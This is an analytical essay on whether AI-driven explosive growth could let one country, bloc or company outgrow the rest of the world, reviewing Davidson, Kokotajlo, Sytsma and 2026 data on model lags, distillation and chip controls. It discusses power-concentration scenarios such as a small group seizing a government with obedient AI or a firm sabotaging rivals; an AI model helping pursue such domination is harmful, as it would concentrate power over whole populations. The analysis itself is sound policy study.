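Davidson begins with two countries that follow the same accelerating growth path and neither trade with nor copy each other. One is 50% larger, which at 3% annual growth puts it 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead, but if output eventually doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large as the follower and has more than 99% of their combined output.

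Trading partners supply each other's inputs, so Davidson treats a whole trading bloc as the unit that grows. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading, grow faster and leave it behind. The United States might try to strike favourable deals with each country separately, but he doubts this would work, because it would shrink into irrelevance without a deal and so would be in a weak position to bargain. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

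Starting above half determines which bloc gains, but the size of the gain depends on how far above half it starts and how long growth keeps accelerating. The table applies the hyperbolic equation from Davidson's basic case to two blocs that don't trade with or copy each other.

| Larger bloc's starting share of world output | Growth in its output before it reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold |
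| 55% | 36-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold |

A bloc that starts with 51% of world output has to grow almost 200-fold to reach 90%, by which time the smaller bloc would have grown nearly 23-fold. People in the smaller bloc could then be far richer than anyone is today, even though their share of world output would have fallen from 49% to 10%. If growth levels off sooner, because minerals are scarce or research stops producing gains, the larger bloc never reaches 90%.

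### Whether the United States would reach half

Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50% of world output because of its lead in AI. As a precedent, he notes that Britain's share rose eightfold, and says a similar rise would take the United States from 25% to about 70%.

He must be multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give 200%. The United States now produces 1 unit for every 3 produced elsewhere, so multiplying its output by eight makes the ratio 8 to 3, a share of about 73%. This method is sensible because, for a country as small as Britain was in 1500, the share and the ratio are almost the same number, so both rise about eightfold.

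The eightfold figure is the problem, because much of Britain's gain came before the industrial revolution. The same method gives very different projections when applied to Maddison's figures from different starting dates.

| Britain's rise up to 1870, measured from | Rise in the ratio of British output to the rest of the world's | US share after the same rise, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8.7 times | 74% |
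| 1700 | 3.4 times | 53% |
| 1760 | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 45% to 50% |
| 1820 | 1.8 times | 38% |

A threefold rise, about what Britain managed while it was industrializing, would take the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 3:3. The United States would then produce exactly 50% of world output, the threshold for outgrowing the rest of the world, but no more. The projection also depends on how we convert currencies. Adjusted for price differences, the United States produces only about 15% of world output, and the same rise in its ratio would take it to 35%. China, at almost 20% on that measure, would reach 43%.

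The industrial revolution is not good evidence that a leader in AI would pass 50% of world output, which the rest of the argument depends on. Nor does it show that the United States would fall short of 50%, since AI might raise its output by far more than steam and cotton raised Britain's, or by far less.

An alliance could produce more than half of world output without any growth. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%) and gets 50.5%. Losing Canada alone would end this very thin majority, though South Korea and Taiwan would add a little to it.

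### Doing without the rest of the world

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and its suppliers and customers are on several continents. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what foreign companies know.

Davidson imagines that output everywhere falls to a third when trade stops. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half and still be on course to outgrow the rest. He thinks the leader might accept the loss because it would not last long. If output doubled every year, a threefold fall would take about 19 months to make up, and if it doubled every week, 11 days. The leader could also negotiate better terms by threatening to stop trading, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell. He finds gradual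 withdrawal especially plausible.

The assumption that output would fall by the same proportion on both sides is a convenient one. If the leader had 60% of world output and fell to a third of its previous level, while everyone else fell only to half of theirs, the two sides would end up equal. Which side suffered more would depend on who made the parts that were hardest to replace, and today much of the chip industry is outside the United States. The recovery times also depend on growth continuing at the same pace while the leader rebuilds its supply chains, but fast growth requires those supply chains.

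### What it would take to stop copying

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously than the other objections. Followers can copy discoveries that took the leader years to make. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time, which gave rivals a valuable clue about how to build their own. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train other models on its answers. Robots and phones are even harder to protect, because foreign buyers can take them apart.

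A government that wanted to keep its companies' know-how from spreading abroad would have to block some of their profitable sales. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both gain, but other foreign firms may also learn how to build robots. The American firm has no reason to care about that. In principle the government could charge foreigners for the knowledge as well as the robot, but Davidson thinks this would take very impressive coordination. Britain's Parliament failed at the easier task of stopping machinery from leaving through its ports.

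He also expects most of the new factories to be abroad. AGI would give the United States a huge supply of thinking, but thinking is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI systems would therefore tell German workers how to make robots in German factories. Those robots would build more robots nearby, so each generation would start out as spread across the world as the last. If several AI companies competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the gains. A monopoly could charge much more, but the output would still count as German and the German government could tax it.

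Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He sees two main ways that might happen. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run the government and control trade. Alternatively, and more likely in his view, the United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries fell far behind. A bloc led by China could also do the same to the United States and its allies. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

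### How long a lead has to last

A leader might not need to block copying for long if AI improved fast enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the length of a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for technologies such as nuclear weapons and satellites, the winner typically led by a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, a project with such a lead would finish it before its closest rival had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if it lasted months or a few years.

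Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that nobody took over the world during the industrial revolution because spies had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. A company developing AI could keep its ideas to itself, and would need to do so for only a few years. But he accepted that if most of the progress is public, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start would probably have enough of a lead. It could gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns instead of having to fight one.

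By 2025 Kokotajlo had become more confident about large leads, and he told Davidson in an online exchange that blocking diffusion might take little effort. As in 2019, he argued that copying happens at human speed. If AI made progress 100 times faster in one country, foreign engineers would still need months to work out how a new product worked, and by then it would be obsolete. Once AI systems did the research, no human employee would know the important secrets, so foreign governments would have nobody to bribe or recruit. A country with smarter AI could also keep hackers out more easily. On this view, even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world if it were six months ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

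Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but he thought technology spreads much less through spies than through products that companies sell openly. He also saw no reason why AI would speed up copying less than invention. An engineer who has the finished product starts with more clues than its inventor had, and AI could help them both.

Davidson had assumed that other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had assumed that they would have to rely on people. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. He accepted that Germany could not keep up by using Chinese AI that was six months behind. But he expected the gains from better software to run out eventually, which would let Germany get AI about as good as the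 leader's. Germany would then have time to catch up if factories and robots still had years of rapid growth ahead. Kokotajlo thought that by then the leader's factories would be growing too fast for Germany to catch up.

They also disagreed about how much protection ownership would give. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with the second-place AI company. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its staff and suppliers. As for factories on German soil, he noted that European colonizers had also built mines and railways in other people's countries. Davidson called the comparison chilling, and India's experience under British rule suggests it is fair.

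The disagreement is about whether followers can use AI nearly as good as the leader's while the leader is still pulling away. If so, AI speeds up copying as well as invention, and the gap need not widen. Otherwise, the leader accelerates while followers keep copying at a human pace, and they fall much further behind in every version of the catch-up model.

### Splits among the winners

Suppose that 100 people each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on through groups of 14, 8, 5 and 3 until only two people were left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

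Davidson gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some people will take the risk, as those who stage coups do. Members could use AI to make binding promises not to split again. They might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that gives them a reason to exclude outsiders but not each other. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from abandoning the other half. He finds the last two most convincing.

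The reply about government works well for one country but not for an alliance. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces 25 of the American-led bloc's 50.5 points, or 49.5% of the bloc's total. Once the rest of the world became negligible, the United States would be just short of the majority it needed to outgrow its allies too. Japan and the European Union would therefore have good reason to want firm guarantees before they helped.

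Even a country with 90% of world output might not be able to dominate everyone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this. An economy that far ahead might find a way to destroy or intercept its rivals' missiles, but growth models can't establish this because it is a prediction about weapons.

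### Unclaimed resources

Growth on Earth may eventually reach limits. Once the leader has discovered nearly everything useful, its growth slows and followers can catch up by copying, so even a lead of 90% to 10% might be temporary.

Davidson thinks a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent economic lead by taking resources that nobody owns yet, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured all the sun's energy could in principle grow about a billionfold, or 30 doublings, if it had enough raw materials. If the United States reached 90% of world output and then took 90% of the solar system's energy, other countries could later learn every technique Americans knew, but they would have only the remaining tenth of the energy to use them with.

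This works even if each country takes only as much as its share of world output. But a country could *increase* its share this way only if arriving first let it take a larger share of space than it already had of world output. A country with 60% of world output might take over 90% of the solar system because it could launch self-copying machines a few years before anyone else. Davidson considers this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. Rivals who saw it coming would have good reason to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, so a leader that did this would struggle to claim that it had followed international norms.

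The nearest historical parallel is the settlement of North America, since the United States has kept that land even though Europeans now have much the same technology. One difference is that people already lived in North America, whereas putting solar panels in orbit around the sun doesn't require displacing anyone.

### One company against the world

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its own research. It might then protect that monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Since AI would soon do far more thinking than people could, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour.

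A company with better AI than its rivals would still need factories and machines. Davidson values the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output, which is far more than any company could buy. The company would have to build machines that built more machines, and overtake the rest of the world before a rival developed equally good AI. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of capital nine months before a rival catches up. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has.

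This result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time.

| Time for the capital to double | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| 6 weeks | $64 trillion | 14% |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that pace, the company would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. He therefore thinks the company probably wouldn't outgrow the world.

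He later added a note to the essay that made the scenario more plausible. He now thinks the doubling time should be measured after the company has used AI to improve its AI software as far as possible, because its systems would then be much more capable than the first AGI, and the company would have had longer to experiment with robots. The doubling time could also shrink. If it started at 2.4 months and halved with every three doublings, the capital would still double nine times in nine months.

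Replying to a reader who had questioned the timing, Davidson described the version he considered most plausible. The company has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of physical capital, which initially doubles every month. To pass $400 trillion in those six months, its capital would have to double between ten and eleven times, or about every 17 days on average. He still thought the company would probably fail. If it had less capital than the rest of the world when rivals caught up on AI, the rivals would build more machines in their next doubling than it had ever built, learn more from doing so and probably overtake it in technology too.

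A company's one advantage over a country is that its managers can refuse sales that would help competitors. But its government could tax it, break it up or take it over, and would have strong security reasons to do so before the company had more industrial capacity than the army's other suppliers combined.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary laws. This helps the companies buy other businesses, such as energy and transport firms, until a few giants in the United States and China own much of the world economy. These giants become partners of their countries' security services and could punish another country by cutting off the AI that its businesses depend on. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how hard it is for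 others to catch up with the best AI. It doesn't require explosive growth. World output might even shrink while ownership became more concentrated, because the companies would be taking over existing production instead of outgrowing it.

### A model with two blocs

The models so far either rule out copying or leave its speed open. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, builds it in. The model follows two blocs, and the main quantities are the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, $x$, and its advantage in how widely it uses AI, $z$, both in logarithms. Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as there are enough chips, they change as follows:

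$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ax + \beta z \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x - bz$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, through copying and through followers' own investment. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it, with strength $\beta$, and better AI encourages wider use, with strength $\rho$. If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the lead fades when $ab > \beta\rho$ and grows when $ab < \beta\rho$.

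For example, suppose each gap would close by 20% a year, so $ab$ is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though its techniques leak out just as fast. The leader can also pull away if $a$ is negative, which means better AI directly helps it improve its AI, and this effect alone widens the gap.

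In the full model, a shortage of chips and data centres can limit how widely each bloc uses AI. This slows the leader at first. But a richer bloc can afford to build more chips and data centres, so the shortage may end up holding back the follower more.

Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Between 20% and 24% of runs converged, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's output per head was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A gap of that size would give a country with 4% of the world's people about 81% of world output. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

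These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let the technology gap's own rate of change vary from −30% to +50% a year, with every value equally likely. More than three fifths of the runs therefore started from the assumption that a lead in AI widens on its own, and those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. The ranges for $\beta$ and $\rho$ also favour divergence. Both run from 0 to 1, while $ab$ can be at most 0.108, so the lead grows whenever $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both above about a third, unless a shortage of chips prevents it.

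The +50% rests on guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would remain unavailable to followers, which is what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. So we can't use the model to determine whether copying would be fast enough. In the model, a leader could pull away without self-improving AI if wide use improved its systems quickly enough, but this rarely produced enormous gaps. Only 82 of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap reached it without a self-reinforcing lead in technology.

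Sytsma also tested whether anyone could stop the process once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and expansion prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of runs with it. Restrictions worked better when they started earlier. The model leaves out new alliances and other political responses, and it assumes that AI does what its owners want.

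### Countries that adopt late

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if no single country dominated. Cristian Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, modelled two regions that differ only in overall productivity. Wages are higher in the more productive region, so firms there use more robots and the region gains more when robots improve. Investors then move their money there, and output in the poorer region falls for a while. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the poorer region's income may fall permanently, because it has more of those workers and the goods they make lose value.

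Robots save less money where wages are lower. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 a year if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 a year if it replaces a worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who might cost $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and have less reliable electricity, and more of their work is physical, which AI may take longer to automate.

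A 2026 analysis of catch-up growth assumes that rich countries and China take 15 years to automate nearly all work and then grow 18% a year, and that other countries follow the same path ten years later. When the later countries finish automating, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had started at the same time as rich countries and China. They miss ten years of extra growth of roughly 16 percentage points a year, which compounds to a factor of about five.

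The ten-year delay is partly a guess based on how earlier technologies spread, but the model also gives a way to calculate it. A country adopts a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If machines are ten times more expensive relative to workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country adopts them about ten years later. If the cost halved every year, the delay would be only 3.3 years, and at the same growth rates the loss would shrink from a factor of five to about 1.7. Faster progress therefore shortens this kind of delay, much as Hanson assumed when he measured leads in doubling times. It would not help a country that lacked electricity or that the leaders refused to sell machines to.

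The analysis assumes that every country eventually completes the same path, but many have not done so with earlier technologies. Those that caught up usually began by using low wages to sell simple manufactured goods abroad, then spent the earnings on better machines. If robots could make cloth more cheaply than the lowest-paid worker, a country starting now could no longer begin with textiles, as Japan did when it started catching up with Britain.

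## Evidence so far on how quickly AI spreads between companies and countries

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether followers will have AI nearly as good as the leader's while the leader is still pulling away. So far, followers have had AI that good. The best models that anyone can download trail the best that American companies sell by about three to ten months, depending on who measures the gap and how. Chips and investment are much more concentrated than good models, and people in the poorest countries hardly use AI at all.

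### Months behind the frontier

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to these "closed" models. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computers can run these "open-weight" models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

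The research organization Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were 3 months behind the most capable models on average. Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models.

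| Date | Follower | Lag behind the best closed or American models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models | 3 months | Epoch AI, general index |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI, nine benchmarks |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months | Epoch AI, general index |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months | AISI, hacking tasks |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | 7 months | Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos |
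| October 2026 | Open-weight models | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, hacking tasks |

It is hard to tell from these estimates whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch's general measure rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking tasks, which was 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025, has fallen. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty.

Part of that uncertainty comes from the definition of a lag. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three solutions: compare the follower with the next model above it, compare it with the next one below, or draw a smooth trend line through the leaders' scores. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Comparing it with Google's Gemini 3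 Pro, which scored 153.5, gives a lag of five months, while comparing it with OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0, gives more than eight. The trend line gives an answer in between. By Epoch's own method, its average gap of 8 points in 2026 corresponds to four months, but Epoch also estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes almost seven months.

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models by one measure and still score well below the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. By this method, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026 because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60.

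The choice of tests matters at least as much. Developers can train their models on questions like those in public tests, but this is harder when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If the private tests are a better guide to ordinary work, most of the lags in the table are too short.

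The closest a follower has come to the leading model so far was on October 23, 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, scored it 55 on its Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Moonshot published the weights on November 4. A month later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi scored 46 or 47 on the index, 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis had probably changed its tests in between, so the lower score doesn't mean Kimi got worse. But a follower that seems to have caught up on one set of tests can still be well behind on the next set.

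Competition among American companies is close too. In spring 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of each other on Epoch's index, a gap equal to three to four months of progress. In Davidson's scenario, a company needs a monopoly on the most advanced AI before it can outgrow the rest of the world, and no company has such a monopoly among the models on sale.

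### A four-month lag in doublings

The growth models suggest measuring a lead in doublings, which for AI could be doublings in the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures this length in hours of skilled human work, for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a follower four months behind is about 1.1 doublings behind and can manage tasks a little under half as long as the leader can. If the leader can do 27-hour tasks, the longest METR reported for a public model, the follower can do tasks of about 12 hours.

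The same four-month lag used to matter less. In 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, four months was about 0.6 doublings, so the leader could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower could. Both calculations assume that a lag measured on Epoch's index also holds for METR's tasks, which nobody has shown.

These 1.1 doublings are not comparable with the lags for cotton spinning, because they measure capability in task length, while the cotton lags were in doublings of Britain's output. When a model can do tasks twice as long, its owner does not automatically produce twice as much, since many useful jobs take an hour and the weaker model can do those too. Output also depends on how many copies the owner can run, what they cost and whether customers want the work. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within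 three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a customer with a fixed budget might have got more done with the weaker model. A lead in capability could still matter far more than its size suggests, for instance if only the leader's model could do AI research by itself.

### How followers keep up

Followers learn a lot from what other developers publish. Moonshot, for example, described the design of Kimi K3 in detail. One of its techniques, a change in how a model's layers pass information to each other, matched the standard design's performance with 20% less computing power for training, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. American companies can use the technique as easily as Chinese ones, so knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. But developers in general are becoming more secretive.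 Their average score on an index of how much they disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index.

Published weights spread AI faster than any description could, because people who download a model such as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* don't have to build it themselves. But that model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that those small enough for a consumer graphics card match the most advanced models within a year.

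The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

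Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of its original design. Writing in the Chinese press, 佘 (2026) used the next model to test the theory that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation (*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released little of note for about two months, and many people concluded that the defences had worked. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came out and did better than its predecessor, which 佘 considers the clearest counterexample to the theory.

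This is evidence against the strongest version of the accusation, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributes. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The new model would still contain anything K3 had learned from American models, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked.

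The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain why K3 was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at other tasks. A distilled model might well do worst on tasks where it had seen few such answers. But CAISI estimated K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and the same pattern would appear if K3's developer had worked less on hacking.

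### What holds them back

A company can prevent distillation and direct copying by not selling its model. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, points out that Epoch's comparison leaves out closed developers' unreleased models, so the real gap may be longer than four months. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. The staff were worried about safety, but keeping the models internal would also prevent followers from distilling them, and public tests would then be a very poor measure of the lead.

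The United States also restricts China's access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. It introduced export controls in October 2022 and strengthened them in October 2023 and December 2024. But in December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that limits on computing power could delay Z.ai's next model into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

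Nearly all Chinese models still train on American hardware, so export controls have not cut Chinese developers off from it. As with Britain's bans on exporting machinery, nobody can observe how long China's lag would have been without the controls. The amount of AI that Chinese companies can run may be better evidence of the controls' effect than the quality of their models, because a company with an excellent model but few chips can serve only a few customers.

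### Chips and money

In January 2026 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, collects many useful figures but also argues for the administration's policy, which it describes as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". The report ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

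*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's Economic Report of the President from April 2026, puts the American share of the world's computing capacity for AI at about 74%. That figure is from May 2025, and companies had built many more data centres by the time the chapter came out. It is based on Epoch's list of large clusters of AI chips, which covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. If Chinese companies are more secretive about their clusters than American ones, the true American share is lower.

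Even if 74% is roughly right, a country can dominate the newest industries without producing most of the world's output, as Britain did in the nineteenth century. The location of a data centre also doesn't determine who controls it. American companies are helping to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where the local government could tax them or shut them down.

Private investment looks even more lopsided, with the Council reporting $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024. But the Chinese government pays for much of the country's AI, and the Council gives an estimate of $56 billion in public spending for 2025. The next edition of the Stanford AI Index put American private investment at $285.9 billion and the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance*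 (2026). American companies' much higher spending has so far bought them a lead of several months, though it also buys the chips to serve more customers.

Some of the Council's arguments are weak. For example, it says it is "not surprising" that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year, compared with 1.1% for the G7. Those figures cover late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, and Qatar joined only in January 2026, so the partnership can't have caused the difference.

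The administration is also seeking a different kind of dominance from the one Davidson considers. It wants American companies to lead the world "through technology exports", and the European Union has agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Those sales would bring in revenue and make buyers depend on American suppliers, but they would also let Europeans produce more with AI. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only by stopping AI from spreading.

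### Use in rich and poor countries

Far more countries use AI than develop it. A Microsoft report of November 2025, which the Council cites, found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Yet Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude more per person than any other countries, and Americans accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT in November 2025, less than the American share of world output at market exchange rates.

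Income still makes a large difference. Middle-income countries accounted for half of generative AI use in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%, according to World Bank research that the Council cites. Rich countries, with about a sixth of the world's people, therefore accounted for nearly all the rest. The average person in a rich country used AI roughly four times as much as someone in a middle-income country and at least 20 times as much as someone in a low-income one. Use has grown enormously since then, so these ratios may have changed.

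The pattern fits what Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies, which reached poor countries sooner and sooner but were used much less there than in rich ones. ChatGPT reached much of the world within months, faster than any machine in their data. The Council lists electricity, internet access, data centres, language and digital skills as obstacles. Some countries may get round the first few by using AI on phones, much as many skipped landlines, but the AI would still have to run in a data centre somewhere.

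Visits to a chatbot are also a poor measure of how much a country produces with AI. Even in the United States, only about a quarter of businesses used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. A country with somewhat worse models could make up for them if its companies adopted AI faster than American companies did.

### Growth so far

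AI has not made any country's growth explosive, and world output still grows by a few per cent a year. Guyana's economy has grown by more than 30% in several recent years, but that growth came from oil.

The Council estimates that investment in AI added 1.3% to American output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025, and compares this to the railway boom of the nineteenth century. This is a large effect for one technology, but it comes from building data centres and buying equipment, which would count as output even if the AI turned out to be useless, and gains from using AI would be additional.

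Most forecasts of those gains fall far short of explosive growth. The Council lists estimates that AI will raise output by about 1% to 45% over ten years, and even the highest would add less than 4 percentage points to annual growth. The exception is a 2001 model by Hanson, in which machines can do every human job and the economy grows 45% a year. The Council mentions this model but excludes it from its analysis.
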